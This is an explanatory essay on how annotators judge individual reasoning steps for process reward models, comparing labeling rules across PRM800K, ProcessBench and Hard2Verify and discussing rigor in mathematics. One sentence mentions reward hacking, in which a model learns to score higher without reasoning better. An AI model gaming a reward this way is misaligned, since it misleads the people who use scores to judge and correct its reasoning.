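# Standards of rigor in step-level labels across mathematics, physics, programming and informal argument

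## What a step label records and where a standard of rigor enters

A language model usually writes out its working on a hard problem before it gives an answer. In process supervision, which is used to train and test such models, a person called an annotator judges each step of that working, whereas in outcome supervision a person or a program checks only the answer. The annotator's verdict on a step is called a step label. In most datasets the label is "correct" or "incorrect", sometimes with a middle value for doubtful cases.

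Judging a step requires a standard of rigor, which is a written or tacit rule for how much justification is enough. A mathematician refereeing a paper, a physicist checking an estimate, a programmer reviewing a patch and a listener following an informal argument use different standards, but their labels are all recorded as ones and zeros. The same step can get a one from the physicist and a zero from the mathematician, and a model trained on both sets of labels gets no information about why they differ.

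### Steps, labels and reward models

A step is one unit of a written solution, such as a sentence, a line, a lemma or an edit to a program. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, set the pattern for much of this work and uses a school problem as an example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. The model calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, multiplies out to 5x = 2(3x − 7) and expands to 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Each line gets its own label. If the model had expanded to 5x = 6x − 7, that line would be labeled negative and the lines before it would still be labeled positive.

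Where one step ends and the next begins depends partly on formatting. Simple rules split the text at sentences or blank lines, and Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, point out that the size of a step then depends on the layout a model learned in training. A lemma written as one block gets a single label, which is negative if there is a slip anywhere in it. The same lemma written over ten lines might get nine positive labels and one negative.

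A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to score the steps of new solutions. It is one kind of verifier, a term that also covers language models acting as judges and programs that check formal proofs. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained estimates the probability that each step is correct, and they multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60. If training on stricter labels lowered each probability to 0.90, the score would be 0.35. A slightly stricter standard can therefore lower the scores of long solutions proportionally more than those of short ones.

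According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a PRM is mainly used to rank candidate solutions so that a system can return the best one, to steer a search while the model is still writing, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model adjusts its behavior to earn higher scores. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds self-correction, in which the system finds its least trusted step and rewrites the solution from that point on. The labels used to train these models come from human annotators, formal checking tools, signals inside a model, or estimates made by sampling many continuations of a half-finished solution.

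Checking only the final answer takes much less work than labeling every step, so step labels need to add enough information to justify the effort. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong in responses with a correct final answer, and 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct in responses with an incorrect one. A single reward for the whole response rewards those 350 wrong steps and penalizes those 1,622 correct ones. Both percentages depend on the standard used to judge a step wrong. Lightman and colleagues also found a benefit from step labels, and their result doesn't depend on that standard because they measured whether final answers were correct. They used different scorers to choose among 100 sampled answers per question on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. The process reward model (PRM),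 which was trained on step labels, chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers.

Some developers have decided that step labels are not worth the trouble. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why the makers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 dropped PRMs early on. For general reasoning, they struggled to define a single small step and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected reward hacking, where a model learns to score higher without reasoning better. Work on PRMs has continued, but the difficulty of judging intermediate steps is largely a problem of standards of rigor.

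### True, following and explained

Calling a step "correct" can mean at least three things: that it is true, that it follows from what came before, or that the text explains it well enough. Lee and Hockenmaier call these groundedness, validity and coherence. A step is grounded in their sense if it agrees with the facts in the question or in the documents that come with it.

A step can follow from its premises without being true. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset that labels factual support and logic separately. In one example, a model's answer gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure and the conclusion are wrong, but the inference is valid, so an annotator labeling logic marks it correct. Conversely,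 the conclusion of "Paris is in Europe, so it is the capital of France" is true but does not follow from the premise.

A third criterion is whether a step is explained. If a solution reads "Next, we add 42 to 16" and the 42 appears nowhere earlier, a reader cannot tell where it came from, even if the number is right and could be derived from the question. How much a writer may leave out is less settled than the other two criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier find no consensus on how far a solution may omit trivial steps. They cite the sentence "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators for one dataset counted as a necessary step and annotators for another did not. Some training data does distinguish between kinds of fault. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), the instructions for describing structural errors require naming the missing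 prerequisite or the circular dependency rather than just calling the conclusion false.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the name PRM differently, for a model that estimates the chance of reaching the right final answer from a given point. This measure concerns success more than justification. A correct but lucky guess scores well, even though it does not follow from the earlier steps and nothing in the text explains it.

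Separating the questions does not give annotators a shared standard. In REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues split factual support and logic into different tasks. Agreement was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of that disagreement comes from ambiguous questions, but it occurred even though the annotators had a narrow task, a written protocol and several rounds of training.

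### What "follows" leaves open

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition that covers two of the three claims: a step is erroneous "if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context". Most annotators would accept this definition, but it does not tell them how to label a hard case, because "follows" can be interpreted in a very wide range of ways.

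On the strictest reading, a step follows only if it applies a rule from a fixed list, as in a formal proof checker. Hardly any ordinary prose meets this standard, since even expanding 2(3x − 7) to 6x − 14 would require citing the distributive law. On the loosest reading, a step follows if it cannot be false while the earlier statements are true. Every theorem then follows from anything, because a theorem cannot be false. The answer x = 14 would follow directly from the wording of the fraction problem, and a solution that gave only this answer would contain no wrong step.

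Annotators work somewhere between these extremes. They accept a step if a suitable reader could fill in the rest, but the definition leaves that reader unspecified. The choice of reader sets the standard of rigor, and usually nobody writes it down. A first-year student and a specialist can therefore both apply the definition faithfully and return different labels.

### Four questions for each domain

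A standard of rigor for a domain becomes concrete once it specifies what a step may use without proof, how large a gap the step may leave, how to settle a dispute over a label, and how to treat the steps after an error.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, explicitly allows a solution to cite a known theorem if the annotator confirms that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the solution states and applies its consequence correctly. Which theorems count as known remains a matter of judgment. A physicist instead starts from conservation laws, a programmer from the documented behavior of a library, and a speaker from what the listeners already believe.

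The size of a tolerable gap is harder to define. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, instruct their verifier to separate critical errors, which break the chain of reasoning, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. They concede that minor gaps may not be well defined, since some readers see a gap where others see a concise argument. What counts as tolerable also depends on the purpose of the work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, sort alleged errors into unreal, minor and substantial, because a minor error is acceptable in a proof sketch but can cause a severe accident in production. An annotator who sees only the text of a step and doesn't know its use cannot make that distinction.

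Annotation projects mostly handle disputed labels by asking more people. For REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues collected five judgments per label and required at least three to agree; 18% of the answers contained a step without that agreement, and these went into a separate file of borderline cases. Pandit and colleagues followed the initial annotation with three rounds of review; grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took 63. Some domains also have a check that doesn't depend on the annotators, such as a proof checker, a measurement or whether a program runs or crashes, but in domains without one, the majority's habits become the standard of rigor.

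Labeling standards differ most in how they treat steps that follow an error. The annotator instructions for *Hard2Verify* include the example of a solution that states 1 + 1 = 3, then adds 5 and gets 8. The label on the second step depends entirely on which rule the annotators follow.

| Rule | Label on "add 5, get 8" | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Error carried forward | Correct, because 3 + 5 = 8 | Many school and university exams |
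| No error carried forward | Incorrect, because it rests on a false sum | Pandit and colleagues |
| Stop at the first error | No label | Lightman and colleagues |
| Label the whole solution so far | Erroneous, as is every longer stretch | Jia and colleagues |
| Separate facts from logic | Correct if the false sum counts as an outside fact, undefined if it counts as an inference | Jacovi and colleagues |

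*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a reason for the caution in several of these rules. After an error, correctness is not clearly defined when a solution follows the right procedure but gets wrong numbers, or follows a wrong procedure but gets the right numbers.

When Huang and Yang's verifier finds a critical error, it skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof. It treats a justification gap more leniently, assuming the conclusion is true and checking the steps that follow. *QED-Nano* (2026), which concerns training a small model to prove theorems, uses the same rule for gaps. So whether a flaw is labeled an error or a gap can determine whether the steps that build on it are checked.

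### One approximation in four settings

The replacement of ln(1+x) by x, where ln is the natural logarithm, is among the most common steps in quantitative work. For small x the logarithm has the expansion

ln(1+x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …

The replacement keeps the first term and drops the rest. For positive x the error is less than x²/2, or roughly x/2 as a fraction of the result. If the step is written with an equals sign, it is false for every x except zero, and an annotator who applied the definition above literally would reject it everywhere. With "≈", the step means that the error is small enough for some purpose, and the annotator has to ask what that purpose is.

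**A physical estimate.** At x = 0.02 the logarithm is 0.01980, so replacing it with x gives an error of about 1%. If the other quantities in the estimate have errors of 5% or 10%, the extra digits would not noticeably improve the result. The approximation is controlled, meaning that its user can bound the error and check whether it is small enough for the purpose. Most physicists would accept the step without comment.

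Suppose a solution replaces ln(1+x) with x to find the limit of (x − ln(1+x))/x² as x approaches 0. The numerator becomes 0, so the solution gives a limit of 0. Expanding the logarithm instead gives a numerator of x²/2 − x³/3 + …, and dividing by x² leaves 1/2 − x/3 + …, which tends to 1/2. At x = 0.02, the original expression is about 0.493. The replacement gets more accurate as x shrinks, but the answer stays wrong because the leading terms cancel and the limit depends entirely on the x² term that the replacement dropped. A grader must therefore mark the step incorrect.

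Suppose one line of a program computes log(1+x) directly and another uses the approximation x. Double-precision arithmetic, the usual format for decimal numbers in software, keeps about 16 significant digits, and neighboring numbers just above 1 lie about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. At x = 10⁻¹⁷ the computer therefore rounds 1 + x to exactly 1, and the direct formula returns 0. The true value differs from x by only about 5 × 10⁻³⁵, so the approximation is correct to every digit the format can hold. An annotator with a mathematician's habits would probably mark the direct formula correct and the approximation wrong, which is backwards for this input. At x = 0.02 the direct formula is accurate, while the approximation has a 1% error that would fail most numerical tests. Neither line can be labeled until someone specifies which inputs the program must handle. Standard libraries offer a function, log1p,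 that is accurate in both ranges.

**Everyday talk.** Someone hears that a town grows by 2% a year and says "so 20% in ten years". The exact figure is 21.9%, and few listeners would object. The speaker has in effect replaced ln(1+x) with x twice. Total growth G over ten years satisfies ln(1+G) = 10 × ln(1.02), and making the replacement on both sides gives G = 10 × 0.02. Over 35 years the same reasoning gives 70%, but the town actually grows by 100%. Most of this error comes from replacing ln(1+G) with G, because G is now 1 and ln(2) is about 0.69. Replacing ln(1.02) with 0.02 is still only 1% off. A listener who accepted the first estimate has good reason to object to the second, even though the reasoning is the same, at least if the town is deciding how much water it will need.

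## Competition mathematics

Some competition problems ask for a short answer, such as a number, which a grader can compare with a key. Others, including those at the International Mathematical Olympiad, ask for a full written proof. Researchers have collected step labels for both kinds under different rules. In 2023, OpenAI's annotators, who labeled solutions to short-answer problems, had to reject a true step if it took too long to check. In 2025, annotators of olympiad proofs had to check such a step themselves, for hours if necessary, and accept it if it was correct.

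### Short answers: the PRM800K instructions

Lightman and colleagues built the PRM800K dataset to train their process reward model. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, described MATH as ranging from ordinary school coursework to the American Mathematics Competitions, which are easier than the IMO. OpenAI published the labels with the instructions for both phases of the work. About 95% of the labels come from phase 2, in which annotators rated each step "great", "okay" or "bad", recorded as 1, 0 and −1.

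A great step must be correct, appropriate in its context, insightful and verifiable. OpenAI defined "verifiable" in unusually concrete terms. The annotator should be able to confirm the step within about 30 seconds, using a calculator for simple arithmetic. If the annotator feels they need pencil and paper, the step is bad because the solution has not explained it well enough. A step may cite a theorem the annotator doesn't know if a quick web search can find it. A step that cites a more obscure theorem is bad, even if the theorem is genuine and correctly applied.

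Most definitions of a valid step don't specify the intended reader, but OpenAI described one who has a calculator, a search engine and half a minute to check the step. The time limit still depends on the reader, because OpenAI allowed extra time for annotators who were rusty in an area such as trigonometry or number theory, and let them judge how much they needed. According to Lightman, the team ended up recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted a job like a teaching assistant's. Someone who last used trigonometric identities at school would be able to verify fewer steps than these students.

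The requirement that a step be insightful concerns strategy more than justification. A reasonable attempt can be rated great even if it leads in the wrong direction, since OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. A correct step that only repeats a known fact, or stalls, is rated okay. The instructions illustrate stalling with a problem that asks for the last digit of 2^10000. A solution might work through 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, noting each last digit. The early lines are great because they help to reveal the repeating pattern 2, 4, 8, 6. Somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10 the annotator should switch to okay, because the pattern should be clear by then. The line for 2^9 is as correct and as easy to check as the line for 2^3, but it no longer helps to find the pattern.

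A step can also be bad because it leads into an obvious dead end or makes the solution go in circles. A −1 in PRM800K may therefore record a false statement, a true statement that was hard to check, or a poor choice of what to do next. The label does not record which reason the annotator had in mind, so a model is trained on the same number in each case. For borderline cases between the three ratings, OpenAI told annotators, "You don't have to be 100% systematic about these gray areas."

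Lightman and colleagues tested how much the middle rating matters by scoring solutions once with neutral steps counted as positive and once with them counted as negative. When their model picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the final answer was correct 78.2% of the time with neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% with them counted as negative. The ambiguity between great and okay steps therefore does little harm if the goal is to find a solution with the right answer. The test cannot show whether it would matter for proofs, which may have no final answer to compare.

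### The missing case in x² + x = 0

The instructions include a short worked example on completeness. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0, and the solution has three lines:

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. For nonzero x, dividing both sides by x leaves x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

Line 1 is good. Line 2 is good, or perhaps okay, because it contains nothing false but leaves it somewhat unclear what happens when x is 0. Line 3 is bad because the solution never returned to that case, and x = 0 also solves the equation. If the solution had divided by x without first setting x = 0 aside, the error would be in line 2, which would wrongly rule out a root.

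A second version of the example asks, in effect, for a proof that every solution is an integer. The solution gives x = −1, states that −1 is an integer and ends with "QED". The claim is true, since 0 and −1 are both integers, and every statement before the last line is acceptable, but the annotator must mark "QED" as bad because the case x = 0 is missing. If the solution adds that x = 0 also gives an integer, every line becomes good. Annotators on this project therefore labeled a closing line by whether the whole argument was complete, which is one of the main requirements of proof writing, even in school algebra.

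### What the annotators knew

Annotators for PRM800K saw the correct final answer to each problem but no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld solutions to avoid biasing annotators towards one route, and supplied answers because these could help annotators notice their own misunderstandings. The answers also gave a strong hint about the labels, because an annotator who saw a wrong final answer knew to look for at least one bad step, a clue that someone checking an olympiad proof usually lacks. Most solutions in phase 2 gave this hint. The team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, so only 13.2% ended correctly.

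Before phase 2, every annotator labeled 30 test questions on which the researchers had already marked the steps that one could reasonably call incorrect. Only annotators who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time continued to phase 2. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test questions into each of the ten rounds of data collection. They removed annotators whose quality fell too far and used common mistakes to prepare teaching material. This procedure brought the annotators closer to the researchers' standard, though annotators could disagree with the researchers on up to a quarter of the entry test and still qualify.

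### Finding the first error: ProcessBench

A year after PRM800K, *ProcessBench* (2024) used step labels to test verifiers. The verifier is given a solution and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions labeled by human annotators. The problems come from four collections, listed here from easiest to hardest: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

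The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the verifier passes a flawless solution and how often it finds the exact first error in a flawed one. A verifier that passed 90% of flawless solutions but found the first error in only 30% of flawed ones would score 45, whereas the ordinary average would be 60. A verifier that passed every solution would score zero because it would find no errors.

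Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found an error in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. *ProcessBench* interprets the increase as evidence that models make more process errors on harder problems even when their answers are right. That is probably true, but the percentages do not separate false steps from unjustified ones, and the standard of rigor has more influence on harder problems. A grade-school solution consists largely of sums, which are right or wrong. A solution to an olympiad problem may rest on a claim that is true but unproved, and whether it counts as flawed then depends on how much proof the annotator expects.

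A reward model outputs probabilities, so testing it on this benchmark requires a cutoff for deciding which steps count as errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, sets the cutoff at 0.5 and treats the first step that scores below it as the error. Raising the cutoff makes the model stricter without changing what it has learned about mathematics.

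### Olympiad proofs: the Hard2Verify instructions

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from ten recent contests, including the IMO and the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of 2025, wrote the solutions. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Annotators could consult the official solutions, search the internet, run code and use language models. Each solution went through four rounds of annotation and review.

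The annotators had to check every computation and inference, including the use of any cited theorem, but not how well known the theorem was. A separate note in the instructions covers "hand-wavy" arguments. In its example, a solution proves Case 1 in full and then states that Case 2 follows by a similar argument. The annotator must check that Case 2 meets the assumptions of the argument for Case 1 and that the same computation carries over. If so, the step is correct, even though the computation for Case 2 isn't written out.

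This rule shifts work from the writer to the annotator, with no stated limit. Pandit and colleagues also count an "unfounded logical leap" as an error, and they give no credit for "X follows from Y" if the solution has not sufficiently justified Y. An annotator therefore has to decide whether a missing computation is an acceptable omission or a leap. A skilled annotator can fill larger gaps than a weaker one, and could accept steps that are justified only by mathematics the annotator supplied.

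The instructions are strict about missing cases. If a proof omits a whole case, no written step contains the error, so the annotator marks the last step as incorrect. If the derivation of an intermediate result omits a case, the annotator marks the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it. In the instructions' example, a solution splits a claim about all real numbers into positive and negative cases, but proves the positive case only for integers. The annotator should then mark the conclusion of the positive case as incorrect. The solution also omits zero, which the instructions don't mention. By the rule for whole cases, the last step would also be incorrect, as in x² + x = 0.

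Neither set of instructions is stricter throughout, as a comparison of particular kinds of step makes clear.

| Step | PRM800K | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| True, but needs pencil and paper to check | Bad | Correct |
| Applies an obscure theorem correctly | Bad | Correct |
| Repeats a known fact | Okay | Correct |
| Concludes the solution with a case missing | Bad | Incorrect |
| Follows validly from an earlier false step | No label | Incorrect |

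The first two rows differ because the projects had different purposes. OpenAI wanted solutions that a person could follow at reading speed, so being hard to follow counted as a fault. Pandit and colleagues wanted to know whether a proof was correct, and were prepared to pay for more than 500 hours of expert work. A model trained on one set of labels and tested on the other would lose points on correct but dense steps, even if it had learned its training standard perfectly.

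### Errors carried forward

The last row of the table strongly affects the statistics. OpenAI published one labeled solution in full. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000, and the solution has 16 steps. Step 3 factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000; the correct factorization is 2⁶ × 5⁵. Steps 4 to 13 factor 20! correctly, and step 14 correctly explains how to combine two factorizations. Step 15 uses 9 and 4 as the lowest exponents of 2 and 5, and step 16 multiplies out the powers to get 320,000 instead of the correct answer, 40,000.

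OpenAI's annotator rated steps 1 and 2 as 0, because they were correct but made no progress, and step 3 as −1. Labeling of the solution ended there. The task took less than five minutes, including ratings for four alternative versions of step 3.

A grader who carried errors forward would mark only step 3 of the 16 as wrong, since steps 15 and 16 reason correctly from the wrong factorization. Under the *Hard2Verify* instructions, steps 3, 15 and 16 would all be incorrect, and steps 4 to 14 would be correct because they don't use the false factorization. Annotators following this stricter rule also have to trace which later steps depend on the error, which they wouldn't need to do if they stopped at the first error.

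The case for carrying errors forward is strongest when the purpose is to assess a student. The slip in step 3 reveals something about the student's arithmetic, and penalizing steps 15 and 16 as well would count the same weakness three times. But a proof is supposed to establish that something is true, which a valid deduction from a false lemma does not do. Pandit and colleagues justify their rule on the grounds that competition solutions must be entirely correct to receive full points.

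Both choices have drawbacks for training. If steps after an error are judged only on whether they follow from earlier steps, a model gets credit for sound local reasoning, but it may assign high scores to a long stretch of text that proves nothing. If the error also makes the steps that rely on it count as wrong, the label on a valid deduction may depend on a mistake made ten steps earlier, and the model has to work out where the fault was.

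The rule also affects how to read the benchmark's headline figure. Annotators labeled 1,080 of the 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify* (58%) as correct. The other 42% may include steps that only inherit an earlier error. By the original labels, 158 of the 200 solutions had at least one incorrect step, so the 780 incorrect steps average about five per flawed solution. If each flawed solution contained only one original error, 158 steps, or 8.5% of the total, would contain a mistake of their own. The true share is between 8.5% and 42%, and finding it would require an error-carried-forward count.

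### Partial credit

Competitions use a finer scale than these labels. IMO graders score each of the six problems from 0 to 7 in whole points. A proof with a small gap can earn most of the points, and useful progress on an unfinished proof can earn a few. Pandit and colleagues took from competitions the rule that a solution is correct if all its steps are correct, which describes only the condition for a 7. By this rule, 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct, although annotators accepted more than half of its steps. IMO graders could have given the other 68 anything from 0 to 6.

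Two solutions with the same number of correct steps can earn very different marks. Suppose one ten-step solution makes nine true but routine observations and then asserts the theorem without proof. Another ten-step solution gives the whole argument but forgets an easy case in its last step. Each has nine correct steps and one incorrect step. An IMO grader would probably give the first at most 1 point and the second 5 or 6, because marks depend on how much of the problem's difficulty a solution has overcome.

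Graders also differ over small slips. *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for people who grade model-written proofs for the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, asks them to grade solutions with typos and small oversights as correct. Pandit and colleagues asked for a record of any error "no matter how minor". INSAIT's graders can also tick a box when they are unsure, and the guide gives the example of a borderline mistake that seems small enough for full marks. A grader who ticks the box for that reason may understand the mathematics completely and be unsure only about the standard. Neither PRM800K's three ratings nor the two labels in *Hard2Verify* record that kind of doubt separately.

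### From 78.3 to 37.3

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, an open reward model with 72 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. On both benchmarks, the task was to find the first error, and the score was the harmonic mean of two success rates. *Hard2Verify* has a stricter labeling standard, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the standard alone may not explain the 41-point difference.

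The problems in *Hard2Verify* are harder and newer than those in ProcessBench. About 78.5% of its solutions are to open-ended questions, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench by Pandit and colleagues' count. The solutions also come from stronger models, whose mistakes tend to be harder to spot. For these reasons, a verifier could score much lower on *Hard2Verify* even if both sets of annotators had applied the same rule.

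The different rules for errors carried forward cannot have caused the drop, because they affect only the labels after the first error, which this score ignores. A general difference in strictness is also unlikely to explain the whole drop. Pandit and colleagues tuned each reward model's cutoff on 100 of the solutions, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9, so a higher cutoff could have corrected a model that was uniformly too lenient.

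The results suggest that the model often flagged the wrong steps. Its published success rates correspond to a sample of 18 flawless solutions and 82 flawed ones. It passed only 10 of the 18 flawless solutions. It flagged at least one step in 64 of the 82 flawed solutions, but the first step it flagged was the actual first error in only 23. Changing the cutoff would not make its judgments reliable. The sample is also small, so a different verdict on one flawless solution would move the success rate for those solutions by more than five percentage points.

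Other verifiers in the comparison were ordinary language models prompted with shorter instructions than the human annotators received. Under these instructions, a correct step has correct content and is logically consistent with the problem and the earlier steps, and errors do not carry forward. The prompt contained nothing about checking a theorem's conditions, covering all cases or verifying a "similar argument". A model that accepted a true but unproved claim could therefore have been following its instructions and still lost points against labels based on the annotators' fuller ones.

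Pandit and colleagues compared a ByteDance model, Seed-OSS-36B, with human annotators and found flawed steps that the model accepted. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 applied Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly certain sequences spread out, but treated only one of the cases it needed. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. The annotators rejected it because of the missing case and because the solution did not state the estimate it used or its choice of a number n. The second objection concerns explanation, so a verifier checking only for false statements would not flag it. In another solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions agree at a single point and then treated them as identical polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted this step, although the inference is invalid by any standard.

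Direct evidence also shows that difficulty matters. When the open model gpt-oss-120B reasoned at greater length under the same instructions and against the same labels, its score for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The standard had not changed, so the 13-point gain must have come from doing the mathematics better. To measure the effect of the standard separately, researchers would need to label the same solutions under each set of instructions and run the same verifier against both sets of labels.

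### Five labels that changed

Four rounds of expert work did not remove every mistake from the labels. In October 2026, Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* for their own experiments. Originally, 42 solutions were labelled valid, meaning that every step was correct. The team found serious faults in five of these, almost one in eight, and relabelled them invalid, leaving 37. A human expert independently confirmed the changes.

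The audit describes one of the five in detail. A large rectangle R is divided into finitely many smaller rectangles with sides parallel to those of R, and no three of them share a corner. An ant starts at the bottom-left corner of R. On each move, it chooses a rectangle with a corner at its current position and walks along a side to an adjacent corner of that rectangle. The task is to prove that if the ant reaches the top-right corner of R, it has chosen some rectangle at least twice.

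The solution's first claim is that every cut inside R must run all the way across, so that the pieces are parallel strips. The argument for this starts with a vertical cut that stops at a point P inside R. The two rectangles on either side of the cut have corners at P. According to the solution, a rectangle above or below P must also have a corner there, and this third corner would break the condition.

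Three rectangles refute this. Let R be the square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (2, 2). Let A be its upper half, and divide the lower half into two unit squares, B on the left and C on the right. B and C both have a corner at P = (1, 1), but A does not, because P is the midpoint of its bottom side. No point is a corner of three rectangles, and the pieces are not parallel strips.

The theorem still holds in this example. An ant that never chose a rectangle twice would have to begin with B, which takes it to (1, 0) or (0, 1). From (1, 0) it could continue only through C, to (2, 0) or (1, 1), and A has no corner at either point. From (0, 1) it could continue only through A, and it would need A a second time to reach (2, 2). The proof fails because its later steps count the ant's moves on the assumption that the pieces are strips. Nie and colleagues judged that no local repair could fix it.

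They describe four of the five relabeled solutions as containing a false step and one as omitting a necessary part of the argument. The distinction between an error and a gap is less tidy when applied to the individual cases:

| Solution | Fault found in the audit | Error or gap |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | Claims that the rectangles must form strips | Error: a counterexample exists |
| 141 | Cites a nonexistent theorem and gets a probability of 1/2 where the official value is about 1/3 | Error |
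| 199 | Uses an upper bound as if it were an equality | Error in the inference, though an equality of this kind can happen to be true |
| 140 | Presents an event as equivalent to itself | Closer to a gap: the equivalence is true but proves nothing |
| 179 | Omits the upper-bound half of the proof | Gap |

The omission in solution 179 is too large to be a matter of style, since that half takes a full page in the official solution. All five faults also fall under the original *Hard2Verify* instructions, which covered missing parts, false claims and misused theorems. The audit therefore corrected mistakes in applying the standard and did not need to make it stricter. Nie and colleagues graded these solutions as rigorous olympiad proofs but still allowed routine omissions.

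The corrections change what some of the published scores mean. On the original labels, a verifier that correctly rejected the five wrong solutions and accepted the other 37 would have passed only 88.1% of the 42 supposedly valid proofs. GPT-5 passed 36 (85.7%), which looked like a tendency to reject valid proofs. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini passed 41 and appeared to be the safer judge of correct proofs, but at least four of those 41 must have been wrong.

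## Research mathematics

A research paper usually leaves out more of its proof than an olympiad solution does. Contestants have to show graders that they can carry out every part of an argument, while researchers write for people who know the field and can omit things such as routine calculations and the proofs of theorems they cite. An omission is legitimate if the missing argument exists and the intended reader could reconstruct it or look it up, but an annotator often can't tell from the wording whether both conditions hold.

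Analysts, for example, often write that "the general case follows by density". Suppose a paper claims that, for any integrable function f on the interval from 0 to 2π, the integral of f(x)cos(nx) tends to 0 as n grows. If f is smooth, integration by parts bounds the integral by C/n, where C depends on f but not on n. Most papers would leave the argument for other f to the reader. A reader who knows the method chooses a smooth g for which the integral of |f − g| is less than ε. Because |cos(nx)| ≤ 1, replacing f with g changes the original integral by less than ε for every n. The integral for f is therefore less than 2ε in absolute value once n is large enough, and it tends to 0 because ε can be arbitrarily small.

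The same phrase fails in a neighboring problem. The Fourier series of a smooth periodic function converges to the function at every point, and smooth functions approximate continuous ones as closely as one likes. But the conclusion "by density, the Fourier series of every continuous periodic function converges everywhere" is false, as Paul du Bois-Reymond showed with a counterexample in the 1870s. If a smooth function g stays within ε of a continuous function f, the sums of the first n terms of their series can still differ by an amount that grows like ε ln n, so no single g works for every n. An annotator who doesn't know to look for a bound that doesn't depend on n would give both uses of the phrase the same label.

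### Rigor as a possible formal derivation

A common explanation of the difference relies on formal proof, in which every line applies a rule from a fixed list. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Yacin Hamami (2022) examines what he calls the standard view, which holds that a proof is rigorous if and only if a mathematician could routinely translate it into a formal derivation. The first density argument meets this condition because a reader can expand the sentence into smaller steps and then expand those. The second does not, because its conclusion is false and so has no formal derivation.

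Without the word "routinely" in this definition, a bare assertion of any formally provable theorem would count as a rigorous proof, because a derivation exists. Hamami makes the word more precise by describing how mathematicians check an argument. They break a large inference into smaller ones until they reach inferences that their training lets them accept immediately. Those inferences have proofs of their own, so in principle the process could continue down to the formal rules.

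In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medalist, thought mathematicians were not very good at checking the formal correctness of proofs, but quite good at noticing where a proof might be weak. In his view, the reliability of mathematics comes mainly from people thinking carefully about ideas. One specialist can explain a result to another in a few minutes, though a written proof for outsiders may run to many pages. If mathematicians become convinced this way, unwritten formal derivations seem to play little part in convincing them.

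Thurston's objection separates validity in principle, which requires that a derivation exist, from validity in practice, which requires that competent readers accept the proof after proper scrutiny. A proof can be valid in practice for years without being valid in principle. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890.

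A defender of the standard view can accept Thurston's description, because the view concerns what makes a proof rigorous and does not require anyone to think in formal terms to recognize one. Probing an argument for weak points, as Heawood did, may be an efficient way to find where a formal translation would fail. Hamami concludes that the view withstands more criticism than its opponents suppose. He also concedes that it depends on the empirical claim that mathematicians judge proofs by breaking inferences down, which observations of mathematicians at work could contradict.

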